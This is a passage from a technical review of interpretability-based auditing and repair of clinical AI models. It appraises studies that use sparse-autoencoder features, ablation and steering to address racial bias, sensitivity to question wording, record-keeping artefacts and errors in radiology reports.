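Ablation reduced the share by 34 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the prompt. But the researchers chose these conditions because the feature responds strongly to them, which gave ablation a good chance of working. They also treat a lower share as better, which is true only until it reaches the real share. In the OLMo study, for example, 69% of invented sarcoidosis patients were Black, compared with about 38% of US adults with the disease, so 38% would be a better target than zero.

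Four tasks were more realistic. In three of them, each covering a different condition, the models read a summary of a real hospital stay and judged whether the patient was at risk. Each summary had two versions, which differed only in whether they described the patient as African-American or white. The fourth task used Q-Pain, a set of written cases in which every patient should receive pain medication, and the models had to say whether to prescribe it.

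The researchers measured bias using logits, the model's raw scores for its possible answers. For each patient, they subtracted the "No" score from the "Yes" score, then subtracted the white patient's result from the Black patient's. A difference of 0.15 would raise a 50% chance of "Yes" to about 54%, and a difference of 0.51 would raise it to about 62%.

| Task | Model | Gap before | Effect of ablation on the gap |
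|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | None |
| Gestational hypertension | 2B | 0.18 | Reduced by 0.03 |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | None |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | Reduced by 0.05 |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | None |

All five gaps were statistically significant. The 9B model was less inclined to recommend pain medication for Black patients, while the 2B model was more inclined to. For these tasks, the researchers ablated every feature they could identify as racial or ethnic (seven in the 2B model and nine in the 9B model), but no gap shrank by more than about a sixth. Ablating race features in five layers instead of one worked no better. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tasks, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected, making the model more inclined to answer "Yes" for white patients.

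Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is easier to isolate in a simple task than when the model reads a full note, where it is more mixed with clinical concepts. The note states the patient's race near the beginning, so earlier layers may already have moved that information to other tokens, in forms that no feature labelled "race" represents. The OLMo study is consistent with this. Intervening in a single layer could change the gender of every invented patient, but changing race worked better when the intervention covered several layers, and even then it was less reliable than changing gender.

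Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models*, studied individual neurons in three open models, partly using sentences from MIMIC-III. They found that information about race was spread over many neurons. Some responded to explicit labels such as "African" and others to countries and languages linked to a group.

They then asked the models to guess a patient's race from indirect cues, such as the need for an interpreter. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Reversing the neurons for explicit labels corrected about 80% of its errors, while reversing those for countries and languages corrected fewer.

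This success may not carry over to clinical tasks. The models had to answer with a racial label, so it makes sense that neurons for such labels had the most influence. A model that estimates a patient's risk of fibroids doesn't need to produce one, and could still use the indirect cues after an auditor had suppressed every explicit cue.

### Influence without a named feature

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), a preliminary draft on mortgage decisions, found that steering a model through a racial signal changed its decisions, although SAE features didn't identify that signal. The model, Gemma 3 12B, assessed 1,500 pairs of applications. Each pair differed only in the applicant's name, with one name typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. The model approved 27.27% of applications with white-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated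 names. It decided differently in only 22 pairs, 12 in favour of the white-associated name and 10 in favour of the Black-associated name, so an audit of these outputs would have found no bias.

The activations still differed between the two groups of names. At the last token of the prompt, Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the average activation for white-associated names from the average for Black-associated names at each layer. They then added multiples of this difference to the activations for 32 approved applications with white-associated names. In layers 18 to 24 of the 48-layer model, adding 40 times the difference turned almost all the approvals into denials. Subtracting the difference had little effect on applications with Black-associated names.

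The same method hardly changed the decisions when applied in early and late layers. This strengthens the doubt about the belligerence experiment, because the white feature came from a later layer than the Black one.

The researchers also searched SAE features at four layers for any whose activation varied with the race suggested by the name, after accounting for income, credit score and other details. The features that varied most had labels unrelated to race. Tripathy and Buckmann offer two explanations: the information may be spread over many features, or a dictionary of about 16,000 features may be too small to isolate it. A third possibility is that the labels were misleading, as the highway feature's label was on clinical text.

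The steering result is also weaker evidence of bias than it may seem. The average difference was about 1% of the size of an activation, so multiplying it by 40 gives a very large push. Nothing in the model's ordinary decisions suggests that it uses this difference. Differences between names associated with the same race, used as a control, flipped far fewer decisions, but they were also much smaller, so multiplying them by the same number gives a weaker push.

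The direction of the effect also varied across models. Steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names in Qwen2.5 14B, while in Llama 3.1 8B it made the output incoherent before it reliably changed decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann also produced biased decisions in Gemma with reworded instructions and a little further training, so the information can affect decisions under some conditions.

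### Why a missing race feature does not clear a model

A feature audit of a clinical model could miss race the way the mortgage study's search did. Even a dictionary with a race feature may capture only part of the relevant information.

Adam and colleagues measured how much information about race remains in notes that don't state it. They took nursing notes from MIMIC-III and from Columbia University's hospital in New York and removed words such as "Black", "African-American" and "Caucasian". Simple classifiers could still tell Black patients from white ones, with an AUROC of 0.83 on the MIMIC-III notes and 0.78 on the Columbia notes.

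Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease and asthma, which pointed to Black patients. Others reflected what nurses chose to record, such as reddened skin and bruising, which pointed to white patients although there is no clinical reason for Black patients to have fewer bruises. "Husband" also pointed to white patients, and "family members" to Black patients. Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes still left an AUROC of 0.73.

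A model could therefore rely on race through features named "skin redness" or "family relationships", and an auditor might see no reason to question them. Clinical experience may not help an auditor spot the problem. When Adam and colleagues showed 42 physicians ten of the redacted notes each, the physicians guessed the patient's race correctly only 54% of the time.

A simulation in the same study shows how this could affect care. The researchers randomly marked half of 4,028 patients as needing a treatment, then assigned it more often to the white patients who needed it. They trained a classifier to predict who got the treatment from the redacted notes, which did not explicitly mention race. The classifier still reproduced part of the bias. When the gap between white and Black patients in the training data was 30 percentage points, its recommendations had a gap of almost 10 points.

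An auditor can test for explicit reliance on race without access to the model's features by giving the model two copies of a note that differ only in the stated race. Because the rest of the note stays the same, this test can't detect reliance on other clues to race, such as bruising. To detect that, the auditor would also have to compare the model's recommendations for real Black and white patients with similar medical needs.

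### Why removing all information about race can harm care

Race can influence a model through many routes, and one way to guard against all of them is to remove every trace of race from the model. Its recommendations would then be statistically unrelated to race, so it would recommend a treatment or raise an alert equally often for each group. Researchers call this demographic parity.

Parity, or flagging both groups equally often, can cause harm when a condition is more common in one group. Suppose the condition affects 20 of 100 Black patients and 10 of 100 white patients, and a model flags exactly those 30. To reach parity with the same number of alerts, it would have to flag 15 patients in each group. At best, it would then miss five Black patients who have the condition and flag five white patients who don't.

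Ablating a feature can remove medical information along with race. The Black feature in the 2B model responds to gestational hypertension and preterm labour, so suppressing it might make the model less sensitive to these conditions in patients of any race. Ahsan and Wallace measured how far the answers shifted on the realistic tasks, but not whether they became more accurate. Suppressing the neurons that Hu and colleagues linked to languages could make a model miss a patient's need for an interpreter.

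Hu and colleagues argue that bias comes from a model using its knowledge of race where race is irrelevant, not from the knowledge itself. Ahsan and Wallace take a similar view, and tried to reduce the influence of race only on tasks where it should not affect the answer. A clear example is deciding whether to offer pain relief after an operation. The fibroids task is less obvious, because fibroids are more common among Black women and a doctor might reasonably consider that when estimating a patient's risk. Ahsan and Wallace counted any effect of race there as bias because they had asked the model to judge the evidence in one patient's history, not how common the condition is in her racial group.

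## Auditing for reliance on wording and record-keeping habits

Race is medically relevant to some questions, so an auditor has to decide case by case how much it should influence the model's answer. The phrasing of a question and the layout of a note should have no influence, which makes them easier to test. The auditor changes the wording or layout, keeps the medical content the same, and checks whether the answer changes.

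### Asking the same question twice

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, ran this test on vision-language models that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They used 26,850 questions about images from hospitals in Boston, Valencia and Hanoi. GPT-4 reworded each question several times, and GPT-5-mini kept only the rewordings it judged would have the same answer as the original question for every possible X-ray, which left 92,856. A flip occurs when the model says "yes" to one version of a question and "no" to the other for the same image.

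The table gives the share of rewordings that caused a flip in five of the models.

| Model | Boston | Valencia | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 6.7% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 10.6% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 9.9% | – | 12.4% |
| CheXOne | 13.3% | 10.3% | 14.7% |
| RadFM | 36.8% | 27.0% | – |

Swapping a term for a synonym, such as "collapsed lung" for "pneumothorax", caused a flip in only 6–8% of cases. Changing the form of the question, for instance from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", caused flips in 25–35%. Some of these flips may be reasonable, since a radiologist who sees a faint, doubtful shadow might answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. Only language models checked the final set, and the paper acknowledges that formal human review would strengthen it.

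A model can also be consistent for a bad reason, since one that always answers "no" never flips. Sadanandan and Behzadan checked for this by replacing the X-rays with blank images. MedGemma 27B kept 85.0% of its answers, compared with 66.4% for the 4B model. The 27B model also flipped less often on these questions (9.4% against 18.2%), and the researchers conclude that some of its consistency comes from ignoring the image. But in the main results (table above), the 27B model flipped more often than the 4B model on the Boston images. The paper's evidence for a trade-off between consistency and use of the image is therefore mixed, but the blank-image check is worth running on any model.

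### A feature for formal phrasing

To find out what changes inside the model during a flip, Sadanandan and Behzadan collected 158 clear flips by MedGemma 4B on the Boston images. They ran both versions of each question through the model, took the layer 17 activation at the last token, and used an SAE to list the features. Feature 3818 was consistently among those that changed most. In one pair of questions about fluid around the lungs, it was almost inactive for the original, and its activation was 268 higher for the rewording.

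They then asked about one image in many ways. The feature scored 342 for "Is there radiographic evidence of X?" but 68 for "Any evidence of X here?", so it doesn't simply respond to the word "evidence". It scored 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?". They interpret it as a feature for formal phrasing that makes the model less likely to answer "yes".

This fits most, but not all, of the five flips shown in the paper. MedGemma answered "no" to "Does this show atelectasis?" and "yes" to the more formal "Is there evidence of lung collapse?". Of the 158 flips, 94 went from "yes" to "no" and 64 from "no" to "yes".

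To test whether the feature causes flips, the researchers removed only its change from the activation for the reworded question:

h' = h_para − (f_para − f_orig) d

Here h_para is that activation, f_para and f_orig are the feature's strengths for the reworded and original questions, and d is the feature's direction in the decoder. The margin is the model's raw score for "yes" minus its score for "no". On average, the edit undid 44.8% of the change in margin. It fully reversed 23 of the 158 flips (15%).

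The same edit had almost no effect on 158 pairs where the answer hadn't flipped. This is a weak control because the feature may have changed little between the questions in each pair, leaving little to subtract. A stronger control used Feature 11042, which is about as active as Feature 3818 but doesn't predict flips. Setting Feature 11042 to zero on every input left the flip rate almost unchanged.

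The researchers seem to have borrowed a dictionary from the right parent model, Gemma 3, although the paper says that MedGemma 4B is built on Gemma 2 and that the dictionary comes from Gemma 2 activations. The listed settings include the Gemma Scope 2 dictionary for a 4-billion-parameter chat model. Google made Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma 3, and the "2" means the second release of dictionaries. Gemma 2 has no 4-billion-parameter version, and *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* uses Gemma 3 4B as the general model for comparison with MedGemma 4B.

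The dictionary's fit to MedGemma is less certain. It leaves only 0.54% of the variance unexplained, which would be a close fit, but the paper doesn't specify whether this figure is for MedGemma or the original Gemma. The edits show that the direction of Feature 3818 matters in MedGemma, but not that the other 16,383 features fit equally well.

The paper also reports that Feature 3818 is strongest at layer 17, where the researchers found it. Google trained a separate dictionary for each layer, and the number 3818 refers to an unrelated feature in each, so comparing 3818 across those dictionaries would not show where the feature is strongest. If the researchers instead applied the layer-17 dictionary to every layer, we would expect a peak at layer 17 whether or not the model handles phrasing there.

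Other kinds of sensitivity to wording may not come from a single feature. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) found that MedGemma 27B's bias toward going along with a wrong hint in the prompt is spread widely inside the model.

### Switching the feature off

Sadanandan and Behzadan next set Feature 3818 to zero on every input. They also used fixed rules to rewrite each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?", an alternative that needs no access to activations. Here a question counts as flipped if any of its rewordings changes the answer, so the rates are higher than in the first table.

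| Change | Flips, Boston | Accuracy, Boston | Flips, Valencia | Accuracy, Valencia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 78.2% | 42.4% | 69.1% |
| Feature set to zero | 10.8% | 76.9% | 33.8% | 67.6% |
| Question rewritten | 12.4% | 77.6% | 35.2% | 68.4% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% | 30.5% | 66.8% |

On the Boston images, zeroing the feature prevented flips on about 210 of 4,407 questions but led to about 57 more wrong answers. The benchmark has only 3,266 Boston questions after filtering, so this test probably included rewordings that GPT-5-mini had rejected. Some of the counted flips may therefore be correct responses to a change in meaning.

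The type of error may matter more than the small loss of accuracy. If the feature makes the model reluctant to say "yes", setting it to zero should produce more "yes" answers, and therefore fewer missed findings but more false alarms. The researchers did not measure how the two kinds of error changed, which a hospital would need to know before using the edit.

Rewriting the question could also work much better than the table suggests. The model was set to give the same answer for the same image and text, so a rewriter that turned every version of a question into the same sentence would eliminate flips. The remaining 12.4% suggests that the rules often failed to recognise equivalent questions. Having users choose a finding from a menu would avoid this problem. It would also work with a vendor's closed model, though the model could still be consistently wrong.

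### Highlighted words that look meaningless

An auditor may find that a model relies on a word or symbol in a written record that seems to have no medical meaning. *Beyond Label Attention*, the 2024 study of a model that assigns billing codes to hospital notes, began with this problem. These models often include label attention, which scores each token by its relevance to each code. In one note, label attention highlighted the word "and" as relevant to the code for a wound infection after surgery.

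In one clinical note, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for failed wound healing was active at the word "and". The word is unrelated to infection, but the model's activation there can include information from the surrounding words. An auditor who took the highlighted word as a sign of a faulty model could therefore have been mistaken.

To check how often this happens, the researchers took the stop words (such as "and" or "the") that label attention had ranked as highly relevant to a code, and identified the features most active at each. They had already recorded the ten codes each feature affected most when removed. For 91% of the stop words, the relevant code was among the ten for at least one of those features. With a random dictionary the figure was 37%, so the test is fairly easy to pass, but the gap is large.

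The ablation results are less favourable to features. The researchers removed the active features from the tokens that label attention had highlighted, then measured the fall in the probability of the most likely code and the total change in the probabilities of all other codes. If the features explain the prediction well, removing them should greatly lower the probability of the most likely code and have little effect on the others.

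| What was removed | Fall in top code | Total change in other codes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features at highlighted tokens | 0.837 | 2.57 | 0.326 |
| Whole highlighted tokens | 0.834 | 2.64 | 0.316 |
| SAE features at all tokens | 0.878 | 183.53 | 0.005 |

Removing features was only slightly more precise than removing the whole token. Without label attention to choose the tokens, the precision almost disappeared. The features therefore suggest a possible meaning for the words that attention selects, but this experiment gives little reason to use them instead of attention.

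The study also tested whether people could understand the features. For each feature, a physician and a medical trainee saw the four tokens that activated it most, with some surrounding text, plus one unrelated token, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. They were right for 49% and 56% of features from two kinds of SAE, and for 44% from the random dictionary. With 100 trials for each, the differences among these three results could be due to chance.

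The two experts did not evaluate label attention. A medical language model did the same task for both methods and found the odd token for 58% of the codes with label attention, compared with 46% and 44% of the SAE features. The study also did not test whether seeing the features helps coders catch wrong codes.

### Suppressing artefacts during training

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, tried to stop a model from relying on record-keeping habits. Their method, CAST, removes features that track the format of a note and then trains the model to make predictions without them. They tested it on one task, predicting from a discharge note whether an intensive-care patient would die within 30 days of leaving hospital. They used 49,832 notes from MIMIC-IV, about 1,830 of which were followed by a death.

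CAST starts with an existing clinical language model, either ClinicalBERT or Clinical-Longformer, which can take longer passages. Mu and Chen trained an SAE with 8,192 features on one layer's activations from 200,000 notes. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the ten passages that most activated each feature. Gemini described the feature, assigned it to a category and labelled it as related to mortality or not.

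They ran this step three times and put a feature on the suppression list only if all three runs labelled it an artefact of formatting or anonymisation and unrelated to mortality. About half of the features that at least one run had labelled artefacts met this standard. Repetition removes unstable labels, but one model can make the same mistake three times, and no clinician checked the list.

Typical entries on the list respond to line breaks, semicolons, tick-box marks such as "( x ) yes", and the placeholders that replace names and dates in MIMIC. A hospital's own notes contain real names and dates, so a model that had learned to use the placeholders would lose that clue when installed there.

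Mu and Chen then froze the layers up to the SAE and trained the later ones to predict death. At every token, they first subtracted all the listed features, just as Sainsbury and colleagues subtracted single ones. The finished model makes the same subtraction in use, so CAST combines a run-time edit with retrained weights.

The table compares the AUROC of CAST, using two kinds of SAE, with ordinary fine-tuning and with a simpler method that deletes the visible artefacts from the notes before training.

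| Model and SAE layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from text | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

CAST significantly improved on ordinary fine-tuning in four of the eight comparisons, three of them with ClinicalBERT. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the significance tests don't account for variation between runs. Small changes in training can affect results as much as CAST does. When Mu and Chen froze only the first four layers of ClinicalBERT, ordinary fine-tuning reached 0.842.

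The predicted probabilities improved more consistently. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. CAST lowered it in seven of the eight comparisons, and its best score was 0.051, down from 0.082. But a model that gave every patient the average risk of 3.6% would score about 0.035, so CAST's probabilities are still far too high to show to a clinician without correction.

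Mu and Chen also blocked an equal number of features related to mortality, to check whether blocking any set of features would have helped, and performance fell. That drop would be expected even if blocking artefacts did nothing useful. Blocking randomly chosen features would be a fairer comparison.

### Results on other data

Much of the case for CAST is that models relying on artefacts fail when documentation changes, for example at another hospital. Mu and Chen ran the trained models on 42,548 notes from MIMIC-III, which have different templates and an older record system than MIMIC-IV but come from the same Boston hospital, so they did not test CAST at another hospital. They say that this is not a test of distribution shift, and 120,000 of the notes used to train the SAE also came from MIMIC-III.

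On these notes, CAST with a TopK SAE raised ClinicalBERT's AUROC from 0.826 to 0.842 at layer 11 and from 0.803 to 0.828 at layer 8. Clinical-Longformer's AUROC rose by 0.005 at layer 11 and fell by 0.008 at layer 8. These results suggest that CAST's benefit for ClinicalBERT persists under some template changes, but they are little evidence of whether it would hold at a hospital with different staff, patients and software.

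### Artefacts in the audit trail

CAST also estimates how much each remaining feature contributed to a prediction:

A_j = Σ f_j (g · d_j)

Here f_j is the strength of feature j at a token, d_j is its direction, and g is the rate at which the model's raw score for death changes with the activation. The sum runs over the tokens in the note. If a feature is active at one token with a strength of 3, and the score rises by 0.05 per unit along its direction, its contribution is 0.15. On 30 notes, Mu and Chen compared these estimates with the effect of removing each feature. The rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.976, but the estimated sizes were off by 38% on average.

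In the main results, the features that raise the predicted risk of death include palliative care and a flare-up of chronic lung disease, while being able to walk unaided lowers it. These look like sensible clinical reasons, but some of the text behind them, shown in the appendix, looks less sensible.

Feature 6730, labelled as a flare-up of lung disease, is described more broadly in the appendix as existing symptoms getting worse or new ones appearing. Its sample text reads "temp > 101.5, worsening pain, / drainage", which looks like standard advice to patients on when to call a doctor. Another feature, which lowers the predicted risk, responds to "major surgical or invasive procedure :", apparently a standard section heading. The feature in the appendix that raises the predicted risk most represents a soft abdomen, a normal finding on examination.

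Feature 6730 and the section-heading feature may therefore be record-keeping artefacts that the suppression step missed. A clinician who saw only the label "flare-up of chronic lung disease" beside a risk score would have no reason to doubt it. An audit trail should show each feature's name and the passages in the patient's note that activated it.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A feature that is active at line breaks might summarise the line before, just as the activation at "and" carried information about a wound. If Gemini labelled that feature as formatting, CAST would remove the summary too. Mu and Chen warn that features for artefacts and workflow may carry valid clinical information or correlate with patient demographics, and recommend that experts review the list.

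### Why retraining can work where an edit fails

Suppose a model calculates a patient's risk as 2a + k, where a is 1 if the note uses a certain template and k is 1 if the patient has kidney failure. The template is common on a ward with very ill patients, so the model has learned to give it more weight than kidney failure. Setting a to zero at run time removes the template's influence, but the weight on kidney failure stays at 1, which is too low without the template. Retraining the model with a held at zero can raise that weight.

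This works only if nothing else in the activations indicates the template. If a second feature, b, is active for the template too, retraining may increase the weight on b instead of k, because b is still a good predictor in the training data. The model would then rely on the template as much as before, through a feature that isn't on the suppression list.

A more reliable approach is to change the training data so that the clue no longer predicts the outcome. Dreyer and colleagues found that retraining their skin-cancer classifier this way worked better than pruning neurons. For hospital notes, a developer could put the same text into several randomly chosen templates before training.

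Sadanandan and Behzadan also tested two versions of MedGemma 4B fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while the original ones stay fixed. One version had added weights in layers 15–19, around the layer where the researchers had found the feature for formal phrasing, and the other had them in all 34 layers. The flip rates are per rewording, as in the first table.

| Version of MedGemma 4B | Flips, Boston | Accuracy, Boston | Flips, Valencia | Accuracy, Valencia |
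|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.7% | 88.3% | 13.1% | 59.0% |
| LoRA in layers 15–19 | 4.2% | 89.9% | 7.5% | 82.1% |
| LoRA in all layers | 3.3% | 84.3% | 10.3% | 40.0% |

Fine-tuning layers 15–19 reduced flips by 37% on the Boston images and 43% on the Valencia ones, without the loss of accuracy that came with zeroing the feature. Accuracy on the Valencia images rose by 23 percentage points, which is too much to come only from more consistent answers, so the fine-tuning must have taught the model something else. These results don't establish that the feature was a good guide to which layers to train, because that would require a comparison with fine-tuning five other layers.

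A repaired model needs new tests. The version with LoRA in all layers had the lowest flip rate on the Boston images, but it answered only 40.0% of questions correctly on the Valencia images, far fewer than the original model. A developer who tested only for flips at the Boston hospital would have chosen the worst of the three models for the Valencia hospital.

A hospital can turn off a run-time edit and return to the original model, whose earlier test results still apply. If the weights are changed instead, the model's accuracy, probabilities and alert thresholds need to be checked again, including for separate groups of patients. Probes and dictionaries may also stop working, as Chopra's fine-tuning experiment suggests. CAST avoids this problem for its own SAE by freezing every layer up to the SAE, but any monitor that uses later layers would need retraining.

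The developer must also check that the repair removed the reliance it targeted. For record-keeping habits, this means entering the same patient's information in two hospitals' templates and comparing the predictions, much as PSF-Med compares two versions of a question. Better accuracy on the original notes can't replace this test, because the artefacts help predict the outcome in those notes.

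## Steering radiology reports away from errors

The repairs described so far try to stop a model from relying on the wrong information, such as a patient's race or the layout of a note. Steering can also target errors in a model's output. A draft chest X-ray report might mention fluid that isn't there, miss a broken rib or place a shadow in the wrong lung. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce such errors in three vision-language models (RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne) by changing SAE features while the model writes.

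Nooralahzadeh and colleagues describe their work as the first SAE steering of medical reports, but Bouzid and colleagues had already steered MAIRA-2 with SAE features in 2025. Bouzid's team chose features mainly by how well their names fitted and tried to add or remove one concept at a time. Nooralahzadeh's team chose features by their measured effect on errors, so they didn't need names. Reports can also be steered without an SAE. In *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for comparisons with earlier scans, removed its overlap with clinical content, and used it to stop a model from inventing such comparisons.

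### Counting errors with GREEN

To choose features by their effect on errors, the team had to count errors in many thousands of reports. They used GREEN, a language model with 7 billion parameters that Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained on 100,000 pairs of reports with errors labelled by GPT-4. It compares a draft with the radiologist's report on the same image and counts the findings that match. It also counts clinically significant errors of six types: false findings, missing findings, wrong locations, wrong severities, and false or missing comparisons with earlier scans. The score is

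GREEN = M / (M + E)

M is the number of matched findings and E is the number of significant errors. A draft with two matched findings, two missing ones and one false one scores 2/5, or 0.40. Papers often multiply the score by 100. GREEN doesn't receive the X-ray, so it counts a correct finding as false if the radiologist didn't mention it.

Ostmeier and colleagues compared GREEN with six radiologists' error counts for 200 drafts, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.63 between GREEN and the radiologists, and 0.81 among the radiologists themselves. In a second test, two radiologists chose the better of two drafts. When they agreed, GREEN scored their choice higher 62% of the time (95% confidence interval 49% to 75%).

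### Screening features by their effect

Each model wrote reports for 3,000 X-ray studies from MIMIC-CXR, selected to include rare findings. The team saved the activations at each generated token and trained TopK SAEs on them, with 32,768 features, 64 of them active per token. For RadVLM, they trained one SAE at each of ten layers and steered at four of those layers (8, 16, 20 and 24). About 80% of the features at these four layers were never active.

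At each steered layer, the researchers compared the quarter of reports with the most errors with the quarter with the fewest, and kept the roughly 500 features whose average activation differed most. This step finds only correlations. A feature for fluid around the lungs could be included simply because very ill patients have longer reports with more to get wrong.

The next step, causal screening, tests each shortlisted feature separately. The team ablated one feature, had the model rewrite the reports for 100 validation cases (cases reserved for choosing settings), and counted the errors again:

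Δ = average of (errors with the feature ablated − errors without the edit)

They calculated Δ, the change in errors per report after a feature is ablated, for false findings, missing findings, wrong locations and wrong severities. For example, if ablating a feature reduces the number of false findings in 100 reports from 160 to 144, Δ is −0.16. The feature seems to cause false findings, so it is added to the list of features to suppress. Features with a positive Δ seem to prevent errors and are listed for boosting. Screening 500 features at each of four layers on 100 cases requires generating about 200,000 reports per model.

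A feature can reduce one type of error and increase another. Ablating Feature 1925 at layer 16 added 37 missing and 15 false findings across the 100 reports but removed 8 wrong locations. The feature ranked among the top three to boost against missing findings and among the top three to suppress against wrong locations. The method suppresses any feature on both lists, so, applied as described, it would suppress this one even though ablating it added 52 errors and removed 8.

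Some results also suggest that the screen measures more than the effect of each feature. At layer 24, ablation increased false findings for 494 of the 500 features. Almost any disturbance at this layer probably adds some, since it is unlikely that nearly every shortlisted feature protects against them. Feature 20872 was clearly active in only 1.5% of a separate sample of 9,951 studies. At that rate, it would be clearly active in one or two of the 100 screening cases, yet ablating it added 23 missing findings, more than one or two reports are likely to contain. The feature may be weakly active in many other reports, the screening cases may be unusual, or some of the change may be noise.

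The team does not report ablating randomly chosen features on the same 100 cases, a control that would show how many errors an arbitrary edit adds or removes. This control matters because, in the medical-question study by Vankadaru and colleagues, altering random neurons had two-thirds of the effect of altering the selected ones.

### Adding only the difference

Once the lists are ready, steering works on every token the model generates. The encoder computes the feature strengths, z. The software then makes an edited copy, z', in which suppressed features are zero and boosted features have twice their strength. The simplest way to apply the edit is to decode z' and blend the result into the original activation:

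h' = (1 − α)h + α decode(z')

This also blends in the SAE's reconstruction error. In the earlier two-number example, the activation h was (1.8, 0.35), the only active feature was jaw pain at strength 1.8, and the decoder returned (1.8, 0). Boosting jaw pain doubles its strength to 3.6, so decode(z') is (3.6, 0). With α = 0.2, the blend is 0.8 × (1.8, 0.35) + 0.2 × (3.6, 0) = (2.16, 0.28). The first number rises as intended, but the second falls from 0.35 to 0.28 because the dictionary has no active feature for it. The second number would fall by the same amount even if we edited nothing.

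Nooralahzadeh and colleagues instead decode both the edited and the unedited strengths and add only the difference, which they call a residual update:

h' = h + α(decode(z') − decode(z))

Here the difference is (3.6, 0) − (1.8, 0) = (1.8, 0), so h' is (2.16, 0.35). The boost is the same, and the second number stays at 0.35. With no edit, the difference is zero, so the activation doesn't change.

To see why this works in general, call the reconstruction error e, so that h = decode(z) + e. Substituting this into the blend gives

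(1 − α)h + α decode(z') = h + α(decode(z') − decode(z)) − αe

The blend is therefore the residual update minus a share of e. In RadVLM's steered layers, the original and rebuilt activations had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.985, so e was at least 17–25% of the activation's length. Blending damaged the reports sharply once α reached 0.25.

The subtraction that Sainsbury and colleagues used on health records is the same update with one feature set to zero and α = 1. RadVLM uses α = 0.2, so "zeroing" a feature removes only a fifth of its contribution, and "doubling" it adds only a fifth. Inactive features stay inactive, whereas the MAIRA-2 test added the same amount of a concept at every token.

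### Results for the three models

The team used 200 validation cases to choose α and the number of features for each model, then ran the 3,314-study test set once. The table gives scores before and after steering. RadGraph compares the anatomy and observations mentioned in the two reports, CheXbert compares 14 common findings, and BERTScore measures how similar their wording is. The composite is 40% GREEN, 30% RadGraph, 20% CheXbert and 10% BERTScore.

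| Measure | RadVLM | LLaVA-Rad | CheXOne |
|---|---|---|---|
| GREEN | 27.7 → 28.8 | 28.5 → 31.4 | 22.3 → 24.9 |
| RadGraph | 18.6 → 21.0 | 16.8 → 19.4 | 18.9 → 20.2 |
| CheXbert | 47.7 → 50.3 | 53.3 → 52.6 | 35.5 → 38.7 |
| BERTScore | 52.9 → 53.0 | 48.9 → 54.0 | 49.5 → 54.6 |
| Composite | 31.5 → 33.2 | 33.3 → 35.7 | 25.0 → 29.2 |
| Reported relative gain in composite | 5.4% | 7.2% | 17.0% |

The GREEN gains are statistically significant for all three models. LLaVA-Rad's CheXbert score fell, so its reports became slightly worse at naming the 14 common findings.

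The 17.0% gain in CheXOne's composite score can't be right if the other figures are correct. The composite is a weighted average of four scores, so its relative gain can't exceed the largest of theirs, which is 11.7%, for GREEN. Applying the weights to the unsteered scores gives a composite of 26.6 instead of the reported 25.0, which makes the gain about 10%.

Steering raised RadVLM's GREEN score by less than the difference between two measurements of the unsteered model. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, reports a GREEN score of 29.1 for unsteered RadVLM, higher than the steered score in the table. The two papers appear to use the same test set, since their scores for LLaVA-Rad are almost identical. Some other difference in how RadVLM generated its reports may therefore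 matter more than the steering.

Gundersen and colleagues raised RadVLM's score from 29.1 to 32.7 with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights to favour reports that score well. The training took about 350 GPU hours, compared with about 27 for the whole steering pipeline. Steering improved CheXOne even though it had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so a developer could use both methods.

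### Fewer omissions, more false findings

The average scores don't show that the kind of error changed. The next table gives GREEN's counts of significant errors for RadVLM on the MIMIC-CXR test set and on 3,307 studies from IU-Xray, a collection of chest X-rays from Indiana University. The team kept the same SAEs, feature lists and settings for IU-Xray.

| Error type | MIMIC-CXR | Change | IU-Xray | Change |
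|---|---|---|---|---|
| False finding | 5,305 → 6,417 | +1,112 | 2,140 → 2,363 | +223 |
| Missing finding | 7,888 → 7,234 | −654 | 6,498 → 5,648 | −850 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 → 1,208 | +168 | 203 → 279 | +76 |
| Wrong severity | 881 → 953 | +72 | 310 → 245 | −65 |
| False comparison | 194 → 136 | −58 | 299 → 221 | −78 |
| Missing comparison | 71 → 66 | −5 | 115 → 96 | −19 |
| All significant errors | 15,379 → 16,014 | +635 | 9,565 → 8,852 | −713 |

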